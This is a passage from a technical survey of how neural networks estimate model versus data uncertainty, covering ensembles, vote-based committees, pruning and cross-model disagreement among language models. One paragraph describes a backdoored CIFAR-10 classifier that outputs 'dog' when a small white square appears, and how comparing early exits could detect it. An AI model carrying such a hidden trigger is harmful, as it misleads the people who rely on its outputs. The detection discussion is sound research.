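These are ordinary test images, so they serve as the control described above. In the frozen Wide ResNet, the best internal classifier is almost six points less accurate than the full network, and the earlier ones are worse. Part of their disagreement with the final output must therefore come from missing features. Training the internal classifiers and the network together largely removes the accuracy gap at the best layer, but it also changes the network whose uncertainty is to be measured.

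The paper's "confusion" score measures how much the internal classifiers disagree with the final output. After normalisation, it averaged −0.3 for correct predictions and 0.7 for wrong ones. This link with errors doesn't show that the score measures model uncertainty, because data uncertainty could produce the same link. If a photograph is blurred or ambiguous, classifiers at different layers are also likely to give different predictions, and the network is more likely to misclassify it.

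Sometimes an internal classifier is right when the full network is wrong. VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the Tiny ImageNet test images, and for 16% of all test images, at least one internal classifier predicted the correct label but the final layer did not. Choosing a correct classifier whenever there was one would raise accuracy from 59% to 75%, but this would require knowing the label in advance, and six extra guesses will sometimes include the right label by chance.

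*Shallow-Deep Networks* describes a tampered network, trained to classify CIFAR-10 images normally but to output "dog" whenever a small white square appears in the corner. On images with the square, accuracy fell with depth, from 87% at the fourth internal classifier to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the final classifier. A score that compares the early classifiers with the final output should detect the tampering, whereas the mutual information among the first four classifiers could easily miss it.

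### Ensembles of ensembles

The identity also holds when the members come in groups. Suppose there are G groups of K networks each, let p̄ᵍ be the average prediction of group g, and let p̄ be the average over all the networks. Applying the identity to each group, with p̄ in place of the full network, and then averaging over the groups gives

total mutual information = (1/G) Σᵍ KL(p̄ᵍ‖p̄) + average mutual information within a group

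This is the chain rule for mutual information. The first term is the disagreement between groups, and the second is the disagreement within them. Jain and Bates used the same split to separate the effect of the data sample from the effect of the random seed.

Because of this split, treating each group as a single member understates the disagreement between networks, and larger groups understate it more. Suppose that each separately trained network gives the hairless cat a "cat" probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. Across many such networks, the mutual information is 0.531 bits. If the networks are averaged in random pairs, the disagreement between pairs is 0.266 bits. It falls to 0.126 bits for groups of four and 0.060 bits for groups of eight. The total is still 0.531 bits, but the rest lies within the groups, where comparing group averages cannot detect it.

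The standard formula counts the lost disagreement as data uncertainty. It gives 0.469 bits of data uncertainty for single networks and 0.940 bits for groups of eight, because nearly every group's output is close to 50/50. Averaging has only made the group predictions less dependent on the random seed; the networks have learned nothing more about hairless cats.

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2025) demonstrates this effect and calls it epistemic uncertainty collapse. On a toy curve-fitting problem, disagreement between ten sub-ensembles fell as each gained members. He also trained small Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, combined them into groups, and used photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as unfamiliar images. Disagreement between the groups again fell as the groups grew.

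The result of the grouped experiments follows from averaging, so it is not surprising. It matters because Kirsch finds a similar collapse among single networks as they get wider. The collapse appears in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and in ResNets and vision transformers. These networks were not grouped, so the collapse needs another explanation.

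### Averaging inside a wide network

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act as an ensemble without having been built as one. Its last layer sums contributions from many units. If different sets of units behave like small networks that have learned different rules, the sum works like an average, and two wide networks resemble two large ensembles. They agree with each other because each has already averaged over its internal disagreement. This might also explain why larger networks often appear better calibrated, since averaging several networks' predictions tends to improve calibration.

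The hypothesis predicts that doubling a network's width should about halve the disagreement between networks, if their internal parts keep the same size and behave independently. This is because, for small differences, mutual information is proportional to the variance of the predictions, and averaging K independent members divides that variance by K. Independence is doubtful, though, because units in one network share a loss and can learn to correct one another's errors, whereas members of a deep ensemble train separately.

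To test the idea, Kirsch developed ways to extract diverse sub-models from a trained network. If the network has averaged away its disagreement, the sub-models should show it. He reports that they do, and that extracting them recovers model uncertainty that the network's ordinary output doesn't show. Sub-networks could therefore be useful for more than saving computation, because they could reveal alternatives that comparing a few complete networks misses.

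How informative this recovered disagreement is depends on how the sub-models are chosen. Suppose a network gives "cat" a score of 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9. That score can be written as the average of 2.2 and 2.2, which gives two identical sub-models, or as the average of 4.4 and 0, which gives sub-models with probabilities of 0.988 and 0.5 and a mutual information of 0.273 bits. The full network's output is the same either way, so a search for diverse sub-models can produce disagreement that carries no information about the training data.

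Two checks would make the recovered disagreement more convincing. First, each sub-model should predict familiar images well by itself, which would make it a plausible alternative to the full network. Second, the sub-models should disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Without these checks, more disagreement is weak evidence, because the search was designed to increase it.

Kirsch presents internal averaging as a possible explanation for the collapse, but the collapse does not rule out others. Wide networks may learn more similar functions, with no disagreement inside them to recover. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies networks with more weights than they need, where many settings of the weights represent the same function. Uncertainty about the weights can then remain even when the predictions do not vary. Such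 networks would agree across training runs without containing an ensemble of conflicting rules.

As with the graph networks, a falling mutual information score does not show whether the agreement is justified.

### The hole in model uncertainty

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, had reported a similar collapse without explaining it. They varied the width of a network and the number of training images, using ensembles of ten MLPs and Monte Carlo dropout with 30 masks. They expected the mutual information score to fall with more data and to rise with more weights, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways.

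On handwritten digits, the score fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, the highest scores ran along a diagonal, from small networks trained on few images to large networks trained on many. The score was low for large networks trained on few images, where Fellaji and Pennerath expected a peak. They call this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. Accuracy did not fall in the larger networks, so overfitting does not explain the hole.

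An ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks also behaved strangely with little data. Below about a thousand training images, more data raised the score instead of lowering it as it did above that size, and the scores of correct and incorrect predictions were hard to tell apart.

The hole affects out-of-distribution detection. Fellaji and Pennerath tested the MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 using house numbers as the unfamiliar images. In the hole, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that the unfamiliar images tended to get lower scores than the familiar ones. It was also below 0.5 for small networks trained on many images, a result they could not explain. Detection worked well for large networks with plenty of data.

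The expectation about data is better supported than the expectation about size. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) prove that with exact Bayesian inference, one more random training label lowers the mutual information on average or leaves it unchanged. The expected drop cannot be negative because it equals the information that the new label gives about the test input's label. A particular label can still raise the mutual information, for instance by contradicting what the model had learned.

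For size, they give the example of a linear model that predicts a number from n uncorrelated features. With n_D training examples, prior variance σ₀² for each weight and noise variance σ², the model uncertainty is

n / (1/σ₀² + n_D/σ²)

The model's uncertainty grows with the number of features, n, because each feature adds an unknown weight. If both variances are 1 and there are 99 examples, ten features give an uncertainty of 0.1 and twenty give 0.2. But if the extra features only copy existing ones, and the prior variances are scaled down to match, the model represents the same functions and its uncertainty stays the same. Many units in a wide network may be redundant in this way, which would explain why uncertainty doesn't rise with width but would not explain a fall.

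In the follow-up experiments, Fellaji and colleagues trained MLPs on between 0.5% and 100% of the training data. The networks' two hidden layers ranged from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, the inputs were features from a pretrained ResNet-34. The table gives the percentage of increases in dataset or network size for which the average score moved in the expected direction. The last column is for a modified ensemble they propose as a remedy.

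| Expected change | Dataset | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Conflictual ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data lowers the score | MNIST | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| More data lowers the score | SVHN | 92 | 88 | 97 |
| More data lowers the score | CIFAR-10 | 77 | 42 | 98 |
| A larger network raises the score | MNIST | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| A larger network raises the score | SVHN | 0 | 17 | 98 |
| A larger network raises the score | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 15 | 100 |

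Under exact inference, disagreement would fall on average as data are added, so Fellaji and colleagues blame the violations on a poor approximation of the posterior. They also blame regularisation, such as weight decay, which can pull every member towards the same vague output when there are few examples. Label smoothing, which trains networks to give some probability to every label, made the hole, or low disagreement with little data, more visible. Regularisation explains the hole better than internal averaging does, since averaging alone does not explain why the score rises when data are added. Fellaji and colleagues do not explain the effect of network size.

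The proposed remedy, the conflictual loss, biases each of ten ensemble members toward a different class. For every 20 real training examples, a member's loss includes the equivalent of one invented example labelled with that class. Where there is little data to counteract these biases, the members disagree.

However, the preferences never disappear completely. For an input whose label is certain, a member that favours a different label minimises its loss by assigning probability 1/1.05, or 0.952, to the correct label and 0.048 to its favoured one. Ten members that fit this loss perfectly have a mutual information of 0.14 bits, no matter how many examples they are trained on. The conflictual loss therefore makes the score fall as data increases, as it should, but prevents it from reaching zero when the true probabilities are known.

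More disagreement also did not reliably make the score more useful. On CIFAR-10, averaged over all network and dataset sizes, the conflictual ensemble's mutual information was 0.507, compared with 0.102 for an ordinary deep ensemble. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was also higher, at 0.742 compared with 0.691. On SVHN, however, this AUROC was only 0.010 higher than the ordinary ensemble's, and on MNIST it was 0.022 lower. The ordinary ensemble was better at telling wrong predictions from right ones on all three datasets. The difference was largest on SVHN, where its AUROC was 0.826 and the conflictual ensemble's was 0.782.

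## Disagreement among predicted labels

Every score so far compares the members' probabilities. An older approach, from active learning, reduces each member's prediction to a vote for its top label and measures how much the votes differ. It was first used on problems where this reduction loses no information.

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) studies yes-or-no questions whose answers follow a fixed rule without noise. The method forms a committee by picking an even number of rules at random from all those that fit the training examples. It then asks for the label of an input that half of the committee classifies as yes and half as no. With a large committee, either answer excludes about half of the rules that are still possible, so the learner gains about 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can give.

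One of their examples is a guessing game. A threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and the learner guesses a number and is told whether the threshold is higher or lower. If the learner guesses at random, most guesses soon fall outside the interval where the threshold can still lie, and the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of guesses. If the learner always guesses the midpoint of that interval, the error halves with each guess.

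A two-member committee achieves most of this gain. Suppose the learner draws two possible thresholds for each candidate number and asks about the number only if it falls between them. Each answer then provides 0.84 bits of information on average. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) showed in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that the error of a two-member committee falls exponentially if the information gained per question stays above some positive minimum.

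In these problems, every member gives each label a probability of 0 or 1. The average entropy of their predictions is therefore zero, and the entropy of the votes equals the mutual information score. When members are less certain, the two scores can be very different.

### Counting votes

Let v(k) be the share of members whose top label is k. The two common measures are

vote entropy = −Σₖ v(k) log₂ v(k)

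variation ratio = 1 − maxₖ v(k)

Vote entropy and the variation ratio are both zero when the vote is unanimous. If five members split 3–2, the vote entropy is 0.971 bits and the variation ratio is 0.4. If they split 3–1–1, the vote entropy rises to 1.371 bits, but the variation ratio is still 0.4 because it depends only on the most common label's share of the votes.

In *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2022) trace the variation ratio to Freeman's 1965 work in statistics and vote entropy to Engelson and Dagan's 1996 paper, *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora*. Engelson and Dagan extended query by committee to classifiers that output probabilities. Their program labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. To make a committee, they drew the program's parameters at random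 from an approximate posterior, so members differed most where the training text had few examples.

Training on all the text took 98,000 labelled ambiguous words to reach 92.6% accuracy on such words. When committees chose the text, 18,000 to 25,000 were enough. A committee of two, which requested a label whenever its members disagreed, did about as well as committees of five. The larger committees needed some tuning, and the best results came from multiplying the variance of the posterior by 50. Because this deliberately exaggerated the spread, their vote entropy was useful only for ranking examples, like scores from an arbitrary dropout rate.

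### What a vote leaves out

If every member outputs (0.6, 0.4), the vote is unanimous and the vote entropy is zero, although the members' average entropy is 0.971 bits. If one member outputs (0.51, 0.49) and another (0.49, 0.51), the vote entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels, even though the members almost agree and their mutual information is only 0.0003 bits. Vote entropy can also miss disagreement. If one member outputs (0.99, 0.01) and another (0.51, 0.49), both vote for the same label and the vote entropy is zero, but their mutual information is 0.271 bits.

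Engelson and Dagan deliberately ignored the members' own entropy. They point out that if a label's probability is accurately estimated at 0.51, that label is certainly the best guess, even though it will be wrong 49% of the time. More training data would not change the guess. Their distinction is close to the one between model and data uncertainty, except that their model uncertainty concerns only which label is best.

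Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, illustrate the idea with coins of three colours and a committee of four. The table adds two columns to their numbers, one for the mutual information and one for how much the error rate would fall, on average, if the learner found out which member was right.

| Coin | Members' probabilities of heads | Vote entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Fall in error rate |
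|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.123 | 0.01 |

Vote entropy ranks the blue coin first, whereas mutual information ranks the green coin first by a wide margin. Vote entropy's ranking is better for someone who only has to call heads or tails, because three of the four members would call heads on the green coin even though the members differ widely about it. Someone who has to state a probability, or bet at given odds, should pay for flips of the green coin.

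Even when the goal is only to call heads or tails, vote entropy is a rough guide to how much resolving the disagreement would reduce error. The members that predict heads with probability 0.51 and 0.49 have the same vote entropy as those for the blue coin, but learning which of them was right would lower the error rate by only 0.01.

Researchers disagree about what vote measures estimate. *Mitigating Uncertainty in Document Classification* (2019) measures model uncertainty as the entropy of the label counts from repeated dropout passes. *BFBrain* (2023), on active learning in particle physics, lists the variation ratio as another candidate measure of model uncertainty. *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (2021) classes the same ratio as predictive uncertainty and reserves "model uncertainty" for mutual information. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency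 of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) treats high committee disagreement as a sign that inputs are "underrepresented or ambiguous", which covers both model and data uncertainty.

Part of the confusion may come from how people collect the votes. When all members output (0.6, 0.4), the variation ratio is zero if each votes for its top label, but about 0.4 for a large committee if each draws a label at random according to its probabilities. With random draws, the ratio approaches 1 − maxₖ p̄(k) as the committee grows, where p̄ is the average prediction, and measures total uncertainty.

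### Label changes after pruning and during training

Researchers can also compare top labels between versions of one network. Most of this work was meant to study compression, speed or training, and its connection with model uncertainty came later or remained informal.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied which images are classified worse after pruning removes most of a network's weights. They trained 30 unpruned networks and 30 pruned ones, and found each group's most common label for every test image. If the two labels differ, they call the image a pruning-identified exemplar. This comparison resembles the divergence between a full network and the average of its sub-networks, but uses labels instead of probabilities. Disagreement within a group affects the result only if it changes that group's most common label.

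Hooker and colleagues trained a separate group of networks for each kind of compression. The uncompressed networks were 76.68% accurate on the ImageNet test set, which has 50,000 images.

| Compression | Accuracy (%) | Images whose most common label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers rounded to 16 bits | 76.65 | 2,019 |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 1,819 |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87 | 2,193 |
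| 70% of weights removed | 75.02 | 3,073 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60 | 5,136 |

The first row suggests that many of these changes have little to do with compression. Rounding to 16 bits usually leaves a network's predictions almost unchanged, yet the most common label changed for 4% of the images, probably by chance. If networks are equally likely to call an image "paddle" or "canoe", two groups of 30 intact networks will have different most common labels about half the time. Removing 30% of the weights produced even fewer changes than rounding, so pruning has a clear effect only at higher levels. Comparing two groups of intact networks would have directly measured how often the most common label changes by chance.

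The intact networks correctly classified 39.8% of the exemplars and 81.2% of the other images. The definition of an exemplar explains some of this gap, since at least one of two different labels must be wrong. A study in which 85 people described 1,230 images without knowing which were exemplars is more informative. They judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the exemplars and 9% of the other images. Several objects with more than one reasonable label appeared in 59% of the exemplars and 40% of the other images. Labeling the image required telling similar classes apart, such as two kinds of crab, for 44% of the exemplars and 9% of the others. Blur and other corruption were equally common in both groups.

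An image with several objects has high data uncertainty if the dataset allows only one label. A network may confuse two similar kinds of crab because they look alike in the photograph, which is data uncertainty, or because it has not seen enough examples to learn the difference, which is model uncertainty. A label change under pruning can therefore come from either kind.

*Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) later reported a related pattern in training data. They ranked the training examples by how far a network's prediction was from the label early in training. Pruning changed the loss on the fifth with the farthest predictions 3.5 to 71 times as much as on the rest. That fifth includes atypical examples that are useful for training, but also some with ambiguous or wrong labels.

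Jin and colleagues randomly relabelled 15% to 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images to isolate the effect of wrong labels. The full network fitted the false labels almost as well as the original ones, with an average loss only 0.03 to 0.13 higher. The gap was 1.38 to 2.97 in the pruned network with the best validation accuracy. When a full network predicts an image's training label and a pruned one does not, the label may well be wrong. This inference does not apply directly to a new input, which has no label for the full network to have memorised.

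Pruning also often involves extra training, which can change predicted labels even if no weights are removed. Jin and colleagues repeated the extra training but kept all the weights. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network matched the test accuracy of every pruned network that retained more than 1% of its weights.

Early exits allow a similar comparison within a single network. *Shallow-Deep Networks* counts disagreements between exits, whereas Daneshvar and Samavi later relied mainly on probabilities.

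Zolfaghari Bengar, Raducanu and van de Weijer (2021), in *When Deep Learners Change Their Mind*, compared a network with itself at different stages of training. They trained it for 100 epochs, or passes through the labelled data, and after each epoch they recorded its top label for every unlabelled image. They call the variation ratio of each image's labels its label dispersion. Measuring it takes only one training run, but the network has to process all the unlabelled images after every epoch. In some of their examples, the trained network was confident and wrong about an image whose predicted label had kept changing during the last few epochs.

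They used label dispersion for active learning, starting with labels for a random 10% of the training images and adding 5% at a time. The table gives the test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, after labelling 30% of the images.

| How the images were chosen | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.65 | 58.47 |
| Mutual information from dropout | 90.66 | 59.54 |
| Label dispersion | 90.74 | 60.66 |

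Label dispersion clearly beats random choice, but its lead over mutual information on CIFAR-10 is negligible. It also doesn't distinguish between different causes of label changes. An ambiguous image may keep changing label however much data the network has, and an image the network learns late will have high dispersion even if its label is stable by the end. In 2022, Rabanser and colleagues used training checkpoints for selective prediction. Their system declines to answer when late checkpoints disagree too much with the final label, which gives less weight to early changes.

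### Drawing labels in pairs

Labels can recover both kinds of uncertainty if each member draws them at random according to its probabilities. One label per member is not enough, because two members that output (0.6, 0.4) will often draw different labels even though they agree. The solution is to compare labels from the same member with labels from different ones:

1. Pick a member at random and draw two labels from its probabilities.
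2. Pick a member at random and draw one label, then pick again independently and draw another.
3. Repeat both steps many times, and record how often the two labels in each kind of pair differ.

Two labels drawn from the same member m match with probability Σₖ pₘ(k)². The probability that they differ, averaged over the members, is

W = (1/M) Σₘ [1 − Σₖ pₘ(k)²]

When the learner picks a member independently for each label, both labels follow the average prediction p̄, so they differ with probability

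B = 1 − Σₖ p̄(k)²

The increase from W to B is the average of the squared probabilities minus the square of their average, added up over the labels. This is the summed variance of the members' probabilities:

B − W = Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ(k) − p̄(k))²

W estimates data uncertainty, and B − W estimates model uncertainty. For members at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), two labels from the same member differ with probability 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so labels from independently chosen members differ with probability 0.50. The increase is 0.32, or a variance of 0.16 for each of the two labels:

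0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32

Measuring disagreement between pairs also works in cases where votes are misleading. When all members output (0.6, 0.4), the total disagreement is 0.48, all of it data uncertainty. When two members output (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), the total is 0.5000, of which 0.4998 is data uncertainty and 0.0002 is model uncertainty.

This is the earlier variance split summed over the labels, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation of the predicted probability, which ranks inputs in the same order as the variance. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.85 and 0.98 for three kinds of ensemble, so choosing between the two measures made little difference there.

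Step 2 can pick the same member twice, which happens half the time in a committee of two. If the members are a small sample of the networks that training could have produced, requiring two different members is better. Labels from the two members above then differ with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the increase is 0.64. With M members, this requirement multiplies the increase by M/(M − 1), the usual correction for estimating a variance from a small sample.

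When the probabilities are available, drawing labels is unnecessary and adds noise. Estimating the increase of 0.32 from a hundred pairs of each kind would give a standard error of about 0.06. The method is more useful when a system returns only answers, as many language models do.

### Answers from language models

A language model can answer a question in many different words, so checking whether two answers are identical would overstate how much they differ. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use a similarity score instead. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. For the model whose answer is in question, called the reference model, they compute

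A = 1 − average similarity between two of its own answers

T = 1 − average similarity between one of its answers and one from another model

E = T − A

They call A aleatoric uncertainty, E epistemic uncertainty and T total uncertainty. If similarity is 1 for identical labels and 0 for different ones, A and T are the probabilities that two labels differ. Averaging A and T over every choice of reference member gives exactly W and B, provided each reference is compared with all members, including itself.

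With a single reference model, E is not a variance, and it can be zero or negative even when the reference model's answers are distributed differently from the other models' answers. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the reference gives each one half the time. Any other model's answer then matches the reference's half the time, so A and T are both 0.5 and E is zero, even if the other models all give the same answer every time. If the reference gives that shared answer 60% of the time instead, A is 0.48, T is 0.40 and E is −0.08. Hamidieh and colleagues write that E is zero only when the reference matches the ideal model, but their proof requires each model's own answers to vary by the same amount.

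The main experiments used five models from different developers, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, and ten tasks with 100 prompts per task. They computed A from ten answers by one model and T from two answers by each of the five, so each score used ten answers. A larger language model judged which answers were correct. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones on six of the tasks, averaged over the five reference models.

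| Task | Accuracy of the models | A | E | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several documents) | 0.58–0.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.93–0.97 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 (German to English translation) | 0.91–0.97 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.50–0.65 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.35–0.69 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
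| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.65–0.80 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

T is better than A on average for every task, including the four not shown. With all models and tasks pooled, T has an AUROC of 0.746 and A has 0.707. However, two of the three largest gains, on CoQA and translation, are based on very few errors. Each model made three to seven errors on 100 CoQA prompts and three to nine on translation. The HotpotQA gain is better supported, with 29 to 42 errors per model.

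Comparing models helps most clearly with confident mistakes. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest A, wrong answers had significantly higher E than right ones. A model that repeats the same wrong answer has an A near zero, but the error can still be detected if other models answer differently. Xue and colleagues earlier proposed consulting a second model only when the first model's answers varied moderately, which would miss these cases. E separated right from wrong answers less well when A was high. The 50/50 example suggests that the formula is partly responsible, because E has little room to rise when the reference model's answers vary widely.

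E also depends on how many good answers a question has. Two good summaries of an article can differ a great deal, which raises E even when neither contains an error. Across the tasks, E was better at detecting mistakes when the models tended to answer the same questions correctly than when they succeeded on different ones (correlation 0.72).

T did worse than A in eight of the 50 combinations of model and task, and five of these involved Llama-3.1-8B. On school mathematics, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, but adding E to A lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. E alone scored 0.346, so Llama's wrong answers tended to have lower E than its right ones. Llama probably often disagreed with the weaker models because it was right and they were wrong. E uses the other models as a stand-in for the truth, and this assumption fails when the reference model is stronger than the others.

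The gains in selective prediction were smaller. When the system declined to answer the 20% of questions with the highest scores, accuracy on the remaining HotpotQA questions was 69.2% with T and 66.2% with A. On TruthfulQA, it was 73.0% with T and 75.0% with A.

The split between A and E is less reliable than T itself. Hamidieh and colleagues' formula for A also pairs each answer with itself, and these self-pairs always have a similarity of 1. With two answers per model, half of the pairs are self-pairs, so A is on average half its proper value and the missing half is added to E. Some of the success of E alone may therefore come from variation within the reference model. The comparison between T and A is safer, because T can be computed without A, and with ten answers the self-pairs only rescale A.

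Sampling settings also affect the split. Hamidieh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words more likely. If the only possible answers are two single words with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the first would appear about 77% of the time at this temperature, which lowers A from 0.42 to 0.35.

In a separate test on short factual questions, T raised the AUROC for two older commercial models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other models can be smaller than the reference. For Mistral-7B on trivia questions, adding a single model less than half its size improved on A, and larger models helped more.

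## Training on repeated labels for the same input

Drawing pairs of labels from an ensemble measures how much its members differ, whether or not any of them is right. When people supply the labels, the same calculation measures how much the true label probabilities vary among inputs that a network treats as similar.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose it outputs 50% for 400 scans that it can't tell apart. Doctors may be evenly split on every scan, or they may all agree that 200 need a cast and the other 200 don't. The table shows the labels to expect in each case from one doctor per scan and from two doctors working independently.

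| Scans | One label each | Two labels each |
|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 200 "cast", 200 "no cast" | 100 "cast" twice, 200 mixed, 100 "no cast" twice |
| Half clear each way | 200 "cast", 200 "no cast" | 200 "cast" twice, 0 mixed, 200 "no cast" twice |

With one label per scan, the labels split evenly between the two classes in both cases, however many scans there are. More training might eventually teach the network to separate the clear scans, but until then its average log loss is 1 bit in both cases. That bit is all data uncertainty for the ambiguous scans and all model uncertainty for the clear ones.

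If p is the true probability of "cast" for a scan, the probability that one label is "cast" is the average of p over the group, and the probability that two labels for the same scan are both "cast" is the average of p². The variance of p is the second average minus the square of the first, which is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the clear ones.

### Predicting two labels at once

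Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a network on inputs that each have two independent labels. The network assigns a probability to every possible pair, and training lowers the log loss of the pairs. Let q(y) be the predicted probability that one label is y, and q(y|y) the predicted probability that the other label is also y once the network has received the first. The estimate of model uncertainty for label y is

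V(y) = q(y) × (q(y|y) − q(y))

Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only a student who doesn't already know it. The table shows what a network with calibrated pair predictions would output for three groups of inputs that it cannot tell apart.

| True probability of A | q(A) | q(A\|A) | V(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
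| 0.9 for half, 0.1 for half | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 1 for half, 0 for half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The variance of 0.16 here comes from observed labels, whereas two ensemble members that predict 0.9 and 0.1 have the same variance only because of what they happen to predict. After training, the method needs no more human labels, because the user can feed the network an answer y as if a person had given it and see how far the network's prediction moves.

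If the pair predictions are calibrated, V(y) equals the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of y, among inputs with the same output. The true probability therefore differs from the prediction by √(V/β) or more for at most a fraction β of these inputs. With V = 0.0001 and β = 0.05, at least 95% of the inputs have true probabilities within 0.045 of the prediction. With V = 0.01 and the same β, the distance is 0.45, which rules out very little, so the bound is mainly useful for recognising nearly exact predictions.

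The main test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. The task was to predict the share of people who choose each label. Johnson and colleagues pretrained their networks on other photographs with three labels each, used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and validation, and tested on the other half. In a harder version, they added extra classes and scrambled the pixels in the middle of each image. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual error, summed over the classes.

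| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, treating all uncertainty as model uncertainty | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with a Gaussian-process last layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

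The ensemble's error nearly tripled in the harder version, but the disagreement among its members did not change. Its predictions were slightly better than those of the ordinary pair network, so its weakness was its estimate of its own error. Overestimates and underestimates could cancel in an overall average, so Johnson and colleagues also compared estimated and actual errors within 100 bins. In the harder version, the average gap was 0.134 for the ensemble, 0.022 for pair prediction and 0.011 for pair prediction with the Gaussian-process layer.

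Two details limit this result. Training seems to have drawn a new random pair from an image's available labels each time the image came up, so the test does not show how well the method works with exactly two labels per image. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images. If a network is trained on pairs of labels for furry cats, its pair predictions for a hairless cat may not be calibrated.

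Two labels can also check a network that never trained on pairs. Write a yes-or-no label as 1 or 0, and let p be the true probability of 1 and q the network's prediction. Because the labels are independent, the average of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) is exactly (p − q)². Take the earlier case of a network that predicts 0.9 when the truth is 0.7:

| Labels | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
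| One of each | 0.42 | −0.09 |
| Both 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The average product is 0.04, which is the squared error (0.2²). With a single label, the average of (y − q)² is 0.25, because it also includes 0.21 of label noise. Johnson and colleagues use the products on held-out data to widen the intervals of any method whose error estimates are too low. These intervals are valid whatever process generates the labels. With single labels, useful intervals require further assumptions, as Barber showed in 2020.

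The pair method also works when there are too many possible answers to list. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to answer requests about the digits of π with true statements worded in different ways. A correct answer can have a low probability because it is one of many possible wordings, so they used the ratio C = q(y)/q(y|y), which corrects for this. If the model is calibrated, the chance that y is an answer the true process would never give is at most 1 − C. In the experiment, the rate of false answers was usually slightly below this limit. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, mostly on malformed answers.

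### Matching the whole spread of probabilities

Pairs of labels give the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group, but Ahdritz and colleagues aim to recover the whole distribution. They consider predictors that output a weighted collection of label distributions for each input, such as an ensemble, whose members have equal weights. Such a predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same collection, each label distribution in it is the true one for a share of inputs equal to its weight. For the 400 X-rays, the right output is a single probability of 50% if every scan is ambiguous, and an equal mixture of 0% and 100% if every scan is clear.

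For a higher-order calibrated predictor, the average entropy of the predicted collection equals the true data uncertainty, averaged over the inputs that receive that collection. The mutual information score equals the average KL divergence of those inputs' true probabilities from their mean. Both results hold for any ensemble that passes the test, however it was built, and require no assumptions about how the labels arise. Bayesian guarantees, by contrast, usually require the model family to contain the true distribution.

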